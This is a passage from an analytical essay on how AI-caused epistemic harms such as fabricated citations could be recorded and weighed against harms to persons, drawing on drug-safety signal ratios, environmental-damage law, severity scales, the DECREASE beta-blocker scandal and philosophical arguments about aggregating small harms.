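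The series also needs a rule for which reports belong in it. The Newfoundland report clearly does, but the Western Australian report on a university merger belongs only if its AI errors included invented sources. AIID already allows a record of a whole campaign alongside records of events within it, and a series could work the same way. Anyone adding up totals would then have to count only the individual events to avoid counting Deloitte's fake books twice.

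The three kinds of record provide different evidence about cause. Deloitte's letter establishes the cause for Deloitte's own report. For the 400 sampled reports, the best evidence is that invented sources became more common after chatbots did. At the 2019 rate, perhaps 12 of the 14 bad reports would have been clean, but nobody can tell which 12.

### Retraction databases and air monitoring

Retraction databases show how a record of a single event can address later use of the affected document. The Retraction Watch Database lists tens of thousands of withdrawn scientific papers, with the date of each withdrawal and the reasons for it. Most entries include the paper's permanent identifier, so reference software such as Zotero can warn an author who is about to cite a withdrawn paper. An AIID entry can't support such warnings because it identifies the event, not the damaged document. Adding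 a field for the document's permanent identifier would take little work, but many government reports don't have one.

The database also doesn't have to decide which papers are bad, since publishers do that. But a paper that its publisher ignores never gets an entry. A record that depended on publishers to act would miss nearly all the papers with fabricated references that the audit in *The Lancet* found.

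Air monitoring is the better model for a standing condition. A monitoring station measures the soot in a street without identifying the cars that produced it. EU law currently allows the daily average of one common kind of particle to exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre on no more than 35 days a year. Air monitoring therefore has a fixed method, a timetable and a tolerance. A city can break the rule even if every driver has obeyed the law.

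Auditing a sample of reports every year would work similarly and have similar problems. A sample of rushed consultancy reports would look worse than a sample of official statistics, just as a station beside a main road gives higher readings than one in a park. The method also has to stay the same. If auditors buy better citation-checking software in 2028, they should run it on the older samples too, or better detection will look like a rise in fabrication.

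### The drug-safety ratio

Drug regulators have the most experience with harms that no single observer can recognize. A doctor whose patient develops a rare muscle disease can't tell whether a new pill caused it, but a national database may contain 50 similar cases. *SurVigilance* (2025) describes several such databases, including a Dutch one that receives 20,000 to 25,000 reports a year from patients, health professionals and drug companies.

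*Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that databases of side-effect reports can't give the true rate of a side effect because they don't count the people who took each drug and stayed well. Analysts instead compare drugs with each other, using measures such as the proportional reporting ratio. The same method would work for AI systems.

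Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a database has 2,000 complaints about AI systems. One system accounts for 200 of them, and 30 of those concern fabricated sources. All the other systems together account for 1,800, of which 60 concern fabricated sources. Then

ratio = (30 / 200) / (60 / 1,800) = 15% / 3.33% = 4.5

Fabricated sources make up 4.5 times as large a share of the complaints about this system as of the complaints about the others.

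With so few complaints, some of the difference could be chance. The reporting odds ratio, a closely related measure, has a simple formula for its margin of error. Here the odds ratio is (30 × 1,740) / (170 × 60), or about 5.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 8.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, counted a result as a signal only if the interval's lower end was above 1, the drug had more than 100 reports of the condition, and the result passed a strict test for chance. The AI system would fail the second requirement because it has only 30 relevant complaints.

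A ratio of 4.5 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system invents sources 4.5 times as often as its competitors, or even that it invents them more often. Someone should read the 30 complaints, check that they don't all concern one document, and ask the system for a thousand references to see how many exist.

One reason is that people use the systems for different things. If consultants use this system mainly for reference lists and most people use the others for emails, it will get more complaints about references even if it makes fewer mistakes per reference.

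The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated complaints. If the company fixed its other faults and the total fell from 200 to 100, while the 30 about fabricated sources remained, the ratio would double to 9. If a new fault instead added 800 complaints about medical advice, the ratio would fall to 0.9 and the signal would disappear.

Publicity also affects the ratio. Suppose 20 of the 30 complaints came in the week after a newspaper story about the system. Without them, the ratio would be (10 / 180) / (60 / 1,800), or about 1.7.

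A more basic limitation for diffuse harm is that the ratio can pick out an unusually bad product but can't detect a problem that all the products share. If every AI system invented sources equally often, and users complained about them in the same way, every system's ratio would be about 1, however many fakes there were. Detecting a shared problem requires a standing-condition record.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out when complaints allow a conclusion about actual risk. They studied groups of people, such as loan applicants of a certain age, but the arithmetic also works for groups of documents. Suppose that consultants use one system for 10% of their reports, and that these reports account for 25% of the complaints about invented sources. The system's share of complaints is then 2.5 times its share of reports. If the number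 of complaints per actual case is at most 1.25 times as high for this system as the average, its actual risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25, or twice the average.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and it correctly identified groups already known to be at higher risk. But it requires two numbers that can't be worked out from complaints alone: the system's share of use, and a limit on how much more readily people complain about it than about other systems. AI companies know the share of use, but the limit is mostly guesswork unless somebody checks a random sample of documents.

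### Who should keep the record?

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, from aviation to pesticides, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They found seven design choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is filed.

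The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. A system can help people learn from mistakes or hold them responsible, but it seldom does both well, because a firm that expects a fine is less likely to report itself. American aviation solves this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports that the regulator mostly can't use for penalties. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so confidentiality isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

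A national library might be a better keeper of a record of fabricated citations than the department that commissioned the report. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and a department with invented law on its website has the same incentive. A national library already has extensive records of which books exist, and it has no power to punish consultants. A government could require its contractors to tell the library about any invented source they discover, since voluntary reporting worked badly on the railways. An audit office could separately run the yearly sample.

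Readers are more likely to complain to whoever published the report than to a library. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. So publishers would have to pass complaints on. The agencies should also agree on one form, to avoid the situation in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them.

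Someone also has to interpret the numbers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared AIID's records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires, and concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging risk. They recommend that experts look at all the evidence and declare a phase, as health agencies do for epidemics. The phases include "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion and unmitigated" and "endemic and mitigated". A phase is less precise than a percentage, but often no trustworthy percentage exists. Mengesha and colleagues seem right to recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude.

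### Official truth, partisan filing and overload

The most serious objection to an official list of false documents is that whoever keeps the list must judge what is true. A government could use the list to discredit a report that criticized it. The White House's order to remove "misinformation" from NIST's framework reflects a similar worry.

AIID records public allegations without ruling on each one, and the OECD warns that its monitor's entries are not its official views. Readers sometimes treat such material as findings anyway. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and that four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A series record would make this mistake more likely, because a total of 40 allegations looks like a finding that something happened 40 times. The record should therefore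 give each event a status, such as alleged, admitted or independently confirmed, and break down any total by status.

Partisan filing is harder to prevent, because every entry can be true while the record as a whole is misleading. Suppose two political parties have each published 100 policy reports, and five of each party's reports contain an invented source. Activists check all 100 of one party's reports and only 20 of the other's. They will find five bad reports from the first party and probably one from the second. All six entries would be confirmed if checked, but the first party would look five times as careless as the second. The keeper of the record could reduce the problem by asking filers how many documents they checked, including those with no invented sources, and by comparing organisations only on random samples.

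Recording each event separately could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If each hallucinated reference that Zhao and colleagues estimated for 2025 had its own entry, fake citations would outnumber all the incidents in AIID by about a hundred to one, and a report of a dangerous medical device could go unread among them. Wei and Heim similarly warn against setting reporting thresholds so low that they overwhelm readers.

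This objection is strong against filing every fake citation as an event but weak against the other two kinds of record, because a series needs only one entry with a running count and the yearly audit produces a single figure. Wei and Heim also describe industries in which local systems keep the minor cases and pass on only those with wider lessons. Journals and government departments could keep their own lists of invented sources and send totals to a central database every quarter, while injury reports went through immediately.

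### Errors that anyone can check

A common reply to the worry about official truth is to record only errors that anyone can check, such as an invented book or Deloitte's quotation from the *Amato* case.

This works well for quotations, but showing that a book doesn't exist is harder. A failed search isn't proof, as İlter's false alarms showed. A fair procedure would name the catalogues to search, ask the supposed author, and give the publisher perhaps two weeks to produce the work. An honest author can usually produce it in a few minutes. With these safeguards, the keeper would have little power over opinion, because the keeper would only be reporting that a work couldn't be found.

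But the restriction excludes disputes over whether a real source supports a claim, as with Terry Carney's article, and the formulaic health papers. It also excludes claims based on confidential interviews, which outsiders can't check, and any loss of trust in true reports.

Counting only nonexistent works could also distort behaviour. An AI company could improve its figures by making its system look up every reference before printing it. That would help, but the system might still attach real articles to claims they don't support. The count would fall to nearly zero, and readers might start trusting footnotes that were still often wrong.

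The yearly audit could fill part of this gap. Two people could independently check a few hundred randomly chosen citations to see whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, then publish the share that were supported and how often the two readers disagreed. Because the audit wouldn't name any document, nobody could use it to discredit a particular report. It would be slow and fairly expensive, and the two readers would sometimes both be wrong.

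## How can epistemic harms be weighed against harms to persons?

An audit might show that 14 in every 400 reports by consultants cite invented sources. A government with money for one new safeguard would still have to decide whether that is worse than two wrongful arrests a year. It could put both harms on a severity scale, describe the damage with criteria from environmental law, estimate the cost of repair, or estimate the harm to people who rely on the damaged sources. Only the last method gives a figure in the same units as death and injury, and that figure is usually very uncertain.

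### Severity scales

The tracker run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative rates epistemic harm and physical harm on the same five-level scale, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Mylius, who built the original scale, meant the levels to rank harms only within a category, and wrote that he did not assert any equivalence across categories. A reader could still easily assume that harms at the same level are about equally bad.

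*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scale for a survey of experts, with definitions for ten types of harm. Epistemic harm isn't one of them. The closest types are toxic or malicious content, which includes misinformation, and harm to democratic norms. The table abridges the definitions.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
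|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence | Systematic voter suppression |
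| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, unrest | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Civil wars, people unable to discern facts | Global democratic collapse |

Even the columns with numbers are inconsistent with each other. At the Substantial level, the ranges for casualties and money imply about $1 million per casualty. At the top of Severe, a million deaths are rated the same as $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. This values a life at a hundredth as much in a bigger disaster, which was presumably unintended. Severe physical harm also ranges from about a hundred deaths to a million, so two harms with the same rating can differ by a factor of 10,000.

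The columns without numbers are even harder to compare. Nationwide disinformation that leads to unrest might be as bad as a hundred deaths, but it's hard to believe it is usually as bad as a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, suggesting, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at the same level.

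None of the definitions describes a record that has filled with false entries unnoticed. A medical literature with thousands of invented references might count as Minor, as misinformation affecting thousands of people. A column for epistemic harms could have its own definitions, but someone would still have to decide which of those harms are as bad as a death. Saeri and colleagues think that agreeing on such a scale would take a separate study.

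### How experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and could change their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

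Experts rated the severity of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. "False or misleading information" came fifth, averaging 3.44 out of 5, while the top three risks, which included AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, each averaged 3.49. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm, compared with 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 21.6% included pollution of the information ecosystem, which tied for fourth.

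So experts on AI risk take false information about as seriously as some much more dramatic dangers. But the ranking is weak evidence of how bad epistemic harm is in itself, because the definition the experts rated includes physical, emotional and material harm to people who act on false beliefs. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, explains in its notes to the results that experts were to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible. An expert who expected chatbots' medical advice to kill many people would therefore have given a high rating, even if they thought the damage to knowledge was trivial.

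The averages are also hard to interpret. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they come from numbering the severity levels 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. A risk certain to cause Substantial harm scores 3. A risk with an even chance of being Negligible or Catastrophic also scores 3, although the first risk means at most 99 casualties and the second could mean a 50% chance of more than a million deaths.

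Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Only 71 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in false information, and people who study a danger may well be more worried about it than others.

### Criteria from environmental law

A river can be seriously damaged even if nobody owns it, so environmental lawyers have had to describe such harm without starting from a victim. Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, officials compare a damaged habitat with the condition it would have been in without the damage. They consider how large the change is, how long it will last and whether the habitat can recover. They can disregard changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations and damage that will soon heal without help.

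All of this applies fairly well to epistemic harms. A record of fabricated citations can already have fields for the baseline, the contamination share and reversibility. Following environmental law would add fields for the duration of the harm and for normal fluctuation. For the official copy of Deloitte's Australian report, the harm lasted until October 2025. Normal fluctuation would be the ordinary rate of human error in footnotes.

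Gomez and colleagues make reversibility a separate criterion instead of treating it as a property of certain types of harm. A scale for deaths doesn't need this criterion because every death is permanent, but a corrupted registry is a far smaller loss if a clean backup exists.

In the environmental column of the severity scale, mostly reversible damage is Minor, major long-term damage is Substantial, and the extinction of a species is Severe. An epistemic column could follow the same pattern. Errors that one correction removes might be Minor, errors that survive for years in other documents might be Substantial, and the permanent loss of a national archive might be Severe.

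These criteria describe a harm but don't measure how much it matters. For example, they don't show whether a false claim that has spread to 500 documents for a month is worse than one that has sat in five documents for ten years. US agencies partly solve this problem for habitats by multiplying the area by the share of its ecological function lost and by the number of years. A 100-acre marsh that loses half its function for four years has lost 200 acre-years, and the polluter may have to create enough habitat elsewhere to make up for the loss.

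If 100 of a court's 1,000 published summaries are false for three years, the public has lost 300 summary-years. This count treats all summaries as equally valuable, which they rarely are. An archivist could use it to compare two damaged archives, but not to decide whether losing 300 summary-years is worse than a broken leg.

### The cost of repair

Both kinds of harm can be measured in money, and the cost of correcting a record is often easy to estimate. American courts have debated whether the cost of restoration is the right measure of harm to nature. The federal government once proposed that polluters pay the cost of restoration or the lost value of what they damaged, whichever was lower. In 1989 an appeals court pointed out that a company that killed a colony of fur seals might owe little more than the price of their pelts, about $15 each. The court struck down the rule because Congress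 had preferred restoration, but it allowed for exceptions where restoration was impossible or absurdly expensive.

A footnote has no market price, so here too the cost of repair seems a more sensible measure than the sale value. Suppose checking a footnote takes 20 minutes and a checker costs A$150 an hour. Checking all 141 references in the Deloitte report would take 47 hours and cost about A$7,000, far less than Deloitte's refund.

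The time needed to repair a whole literature depends mainly on whether anyone knows which references are fake. The audit in *The Lancet* covered 125.6 million references and identified 4,046 fabricated ones. If correcting each took an hour, one person working full-time could do it in a little over two years. Without the list, checking every reference by hand at five minutes each would take more than 10 million hours. Better software can therefore greatly reduce the work of repair, but this reduction doesn't make the literature any less false or help the people it has misled.

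The cost of repair does not always reflect how serious the damage is. A false number in a dosing table could kill someone and take only a minute to correct, while an archive that nobody consults could cost millions to restore. Some damage, such as the loss of the only copy of a register, cannot be repaired, so it has no repair cost.

### Expected harm to people who rely on the source

Another way to weigh a false source is by its effects on the people who use it. Health economists measure illness and early death together in healthy life-years, where two years at half health count the same as one year in full health.

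Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a false claim in a medical reference work bears on 10,000 decisions. It changes 2% of them, or 200. Of those, 5% turn out to be harmful, which is 10 decisions, and each costs a patient 0.1 healthy life-years, or about five weeks. Then

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 healthy life-year

Someone who dies 40 healthy years early loses 40 times as much as someone who loses one healthy year. The harm from the false claim can now be compared directly with a death or an injury, which none of the other methods allows.

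Someone would have to estimate each of the three rates, and each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The same evidence is therefore compatible with very different losses. If all three estimates are three times too high, the true loss is 1/27 of a year, or about two weeks. If all three are three times too low, it is 27 years.

The extremes occur only if all the errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three, the total will usually be between about 0.15 and 6.7 years. That 45-fold range may still be narrow enough to decide whether to act, since a correction that takes an afternoon is worth making even for 0.15 years.

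The calculation also helps researchers choose what to measure next. They could estimate the 2% by giving the false claim to half of a group of doctors and comparing their decisions with the other half's. The researchers should subtract any changed decisions that turn out well, because a doctor can choose a better treatment for a bad reason.

This method gives a score of zero to a citation that no one has read and to the afternoon a researcher spends looking for a book that doesn't exist. But it can account for lost trust. If readers ignore a true warning because they have seen too many fakes, an analyst can estimate how many decisions this changed and how many people it hurt. However, nobody has good estimates of how often AI-generated fakes have these effects, so for now the answer would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses.

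### The DECREASE trials

A scandal in heart medicine shows how much false evidence can matter and how hard it is to agree on the number of victims. It happened before generative AI, and people were responsible for it.

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Because surgery strains the heart, doctors hoped giving these drugs around the time of an operation would prevent heart attacks and deaths. The best evidence for this came from the DECREASE trials, led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. Another large trial, POISE, suggested that the drugs might increase deaths. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post, a committee of the European Society of Cardiology combined the data and found no clear effect on deaths but fewer non-fatal heart attacks. In 2009 the committee strongly recommended the drugs for certain patients. Poldermans was its chair (Hawkes, 2013,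 *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*).

In 2011 a misconduct scandal destroyed confidence in the DECREASE trials of beta-blockers. According to the American College of Cardiology (2014), the reasons included fictitious data, although nobody had investigated the first trial, DECREASE I. A team from Imperial College London combined the evidence again without any of the DECREASE trials in *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death* (2014). In the nine remaining trials, with 10,529 patients, starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death by 27%, with an uncertainty range from barely above zero to about 60%.

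An NHS summary reports 162 deaths among the 5,264 patients assigned to the drugs. If the drugs raised the risk of death by 27%, about 34 of those deaths, or one in five, were extra. That is one extra death for about every 150 patients. MDedge, a medical news site, overstated the result when it wrote that more than one in four of the patients who died might have survived without the drugs. A 27% increase turns 100 deaths into 127, so the extra deaths are 27 out of 127.

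The death total is much less certain than the increase in risk. Hawkes reported the Imperial group's estimate that the guideline might have caused up to 10,000 deaths in the UK. At one extra death per 150 patients, 10,000 deaths would mean that 1.5 million people took the drugs because of the guideline. If the guideline had changed the treatment of only 300,000 people, the total would be about 2,000. Two members of the group, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, later suggested that the toll in Europe could be as high as 800,000 over five years. The *European Heart Journal* took their article down soon after posting it.

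The objections in Medical Xpress (2014) also concern the increase in risk. The new result depended mainly on POISE, whose patients received very high doses immediately before surgery. The European guideline recommended a low dose starting days earlier, which no proper trial had tested. A 2013 study of patient records also supported the drugs for some kinds of surgery. If the lower, earlier dose does no harm, the real death toll could be close to zero.

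These are good reasons to distrust the death totals, but they don't justify the guideline. Its strongest evidence had been discredited, so there was no longer a good reason to tell doctors that the treatment was safe. Cole and Francis (2014) were still complaining in August of that year that the European guidelines had been slow to change. The damage to the evidence was clear within about two years of the guideline, while the number of deaths remained in dispute. A database that required an agreed death toll before recording any harm would have recorded nothing when a warning could have done the most good.

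The case also shows how misleading the cost of repair can be as a measure of harm. A small team reanalysed nine existing trials, presumably for a tiny fraction of the value that any plausible method would assign to even a hundred deaths.

### Adding up tiny harms

Many epistemic harms consist of a very small loss to each of a great many people, and philosophers disagree about whether such losses add up to something serious. With deaths, the difficulty is counting them.

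In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but a thousand turns cause agony. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He concluded that an act with no perceptible effect of its own can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

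This is a strong argument for recording fake references even when each one is trivial. No author can excuse a fake by saying that the literature would have been just as unreliable without it. But each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony, so his example doesn't show that a thousand small annoyances to a thousand different people amount to one large harm.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a severe harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes a man, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should do it immediately, however many people are watching. In his view, an action has to be justifiable to each person it affects, so the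 viewers can't combine their complaints, and no single viewer's complaint about missing part of a match comes close to Jones's complaint about being left in agony.

On this view, a million readers each wasting a minute on an invented footnote can't outweigh a wrongful arrest, because no single reader loses more than a minute. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues against this sort of position using the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save some lives, but most people think it reasonable to accept a few more deaths so that millions of drivers can save time. Someone who refuses ever to trade lives for small conveniences would seemingly have to object to the speed limits on most roads.

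Scanlon's supporters can reply that every driver accepts a tiny risk in return for a benefit, whereas Jones is already suffering. This reply is less helpful for epistemic harm, because the people at risk often get no benefit. For example, a patient whose doctor relies on a fabricated trial has not gained anything from the author being able to write faster.

The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because many epistemic harms are serious even if we don't add up trivial ones. If 50 surgical patients die because of false evidence, each has as strong a complaint as anyone could have. Scanlon's objection applies mainly to wasted time, mild confusion and small losses of confidence.

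A loss of one healthy life-year could mean that ten patients each lose five weeks, or that 10,000 people each lose 53 minutes. Norcross might treat the two as equal, but Scanlon would not. Readers cannot apply Scanlon's view to a record that gives only the total, so databases should also record the number of people affected and the size of the largest individual losses.

### Counting the same harm twice

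If an annotator rates the DECREASE trials as a Severe epistemic harm because patients died, and also rates the deaths as a Severe physical harm, adding the two ratings counts the deaths twice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that counts in its tracker overlap because one incident can cause several types of harm. Giving an incident several labels is harmless, but adding up the overlapping counts produces a misleading total.

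One remedy is to base the epistemic rating only on the state of the record and how much people depend on it. Raters would then record in the DECREASE entry that the main evidence for a European guideline was unreliable for several years. They would list the estimated deaths under physical harm, as a range that includes zero, and link the two entries. If researchers later agreed on a death toll, only the physical rating would change.

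Expected harm needs more care because it turns into actual harm over time. Take the false medical claim with an expected loss of one healthy life-year. If an editor corrects it after half of the 10,000 decisions, and a review finds that patients have lost 0.6 years, the record should show 0.6 years of actual harm. The original estimate of one year should not remain beside it, since the second half of the loss will now never happen. (A few doctors may still be using old copies, in which case a smaller estimate should replace it.)

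Adding the cost of correcting a falsehood to the full harm expected from it would count harm that the correction prevents. If a $5,000 correction prevents 90% of the expected loss, the falsehood's total cost is $5,000 plus the remaining 10%. Environmental law handles this by charging a polluter for restoring a habitat and for what the public loses until the restoration is complete.

It is less clear whether epistemic harm should still carry weight once every consequence has been counted. If knowledge matters only because of what people do with it, an entry for epistemic harm is only an early warning, and its weight should fall to zero when all the effects are known. If people have a stake in the record itself, as the case for counting diffuse harm assumes, some weight should remain even when nobody has suffered. That weight is probably small for most individual documents, but it could be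 large for a census or a country's court judgments, which people will use for purposes that nobody can yet list.

### One score or separate columns

People who allocate budgets want a single number for severity. An early CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database gave each incident an overall severity rating, and put deaths at the same level as serious social or political disruption. This made incidents easy to sort, but anyone who thought deaths were worse had no way to separate the two in the ratings.

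Any rule for combining columns has a similar effect. Taking the highest rating, as Saeri's experts did, makes an incident that is Substantial in one way equal to an incident that is Substantial in five. Gomez and colleagues had this problem when they rated Grok's sexualised deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots. Each reached the third level in several categories and the fourth in none, and the scale had no way to combine the ratings. Adding the ratings would avoid that problem, but the total would then depend on the number of categories. The tracker went from ten categories to 13, so the total for an incident involving misinformation could rise just because there was a new column to score it in.

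Gomez and colleagues call the use of one scale for very different harms "implicit commensuration" and point out that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage. Recording each kind of harm in a separate column keeps the judgement about relative importance visible and lets different readers apply different weights to the same record. It doesn't remove the bias, since a reader may still look first at the column with numbers in it.

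A decision-maker can then ask what weight would change the decision. Suppose a safeguard could prevent either 1,000 invented references, each of which wastes half an hour of someone's time, or one wrongful arrest that leads to ten days in jail. The references would take up 500 hours and the arrest 240. If these hours can be added up at all, preventing the references is better only if an hour spent checking an invented reference is more than 0.48 times as bad as an hour in jail. Hardly anyone would accept that, so preventing the arrest should come first.

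The answer could change if the references were in a surgical guideline. Wasted time would then be the smallest part of the harm, and the comparison would depend on how many operations the guideline affected and how many patients it harmed.
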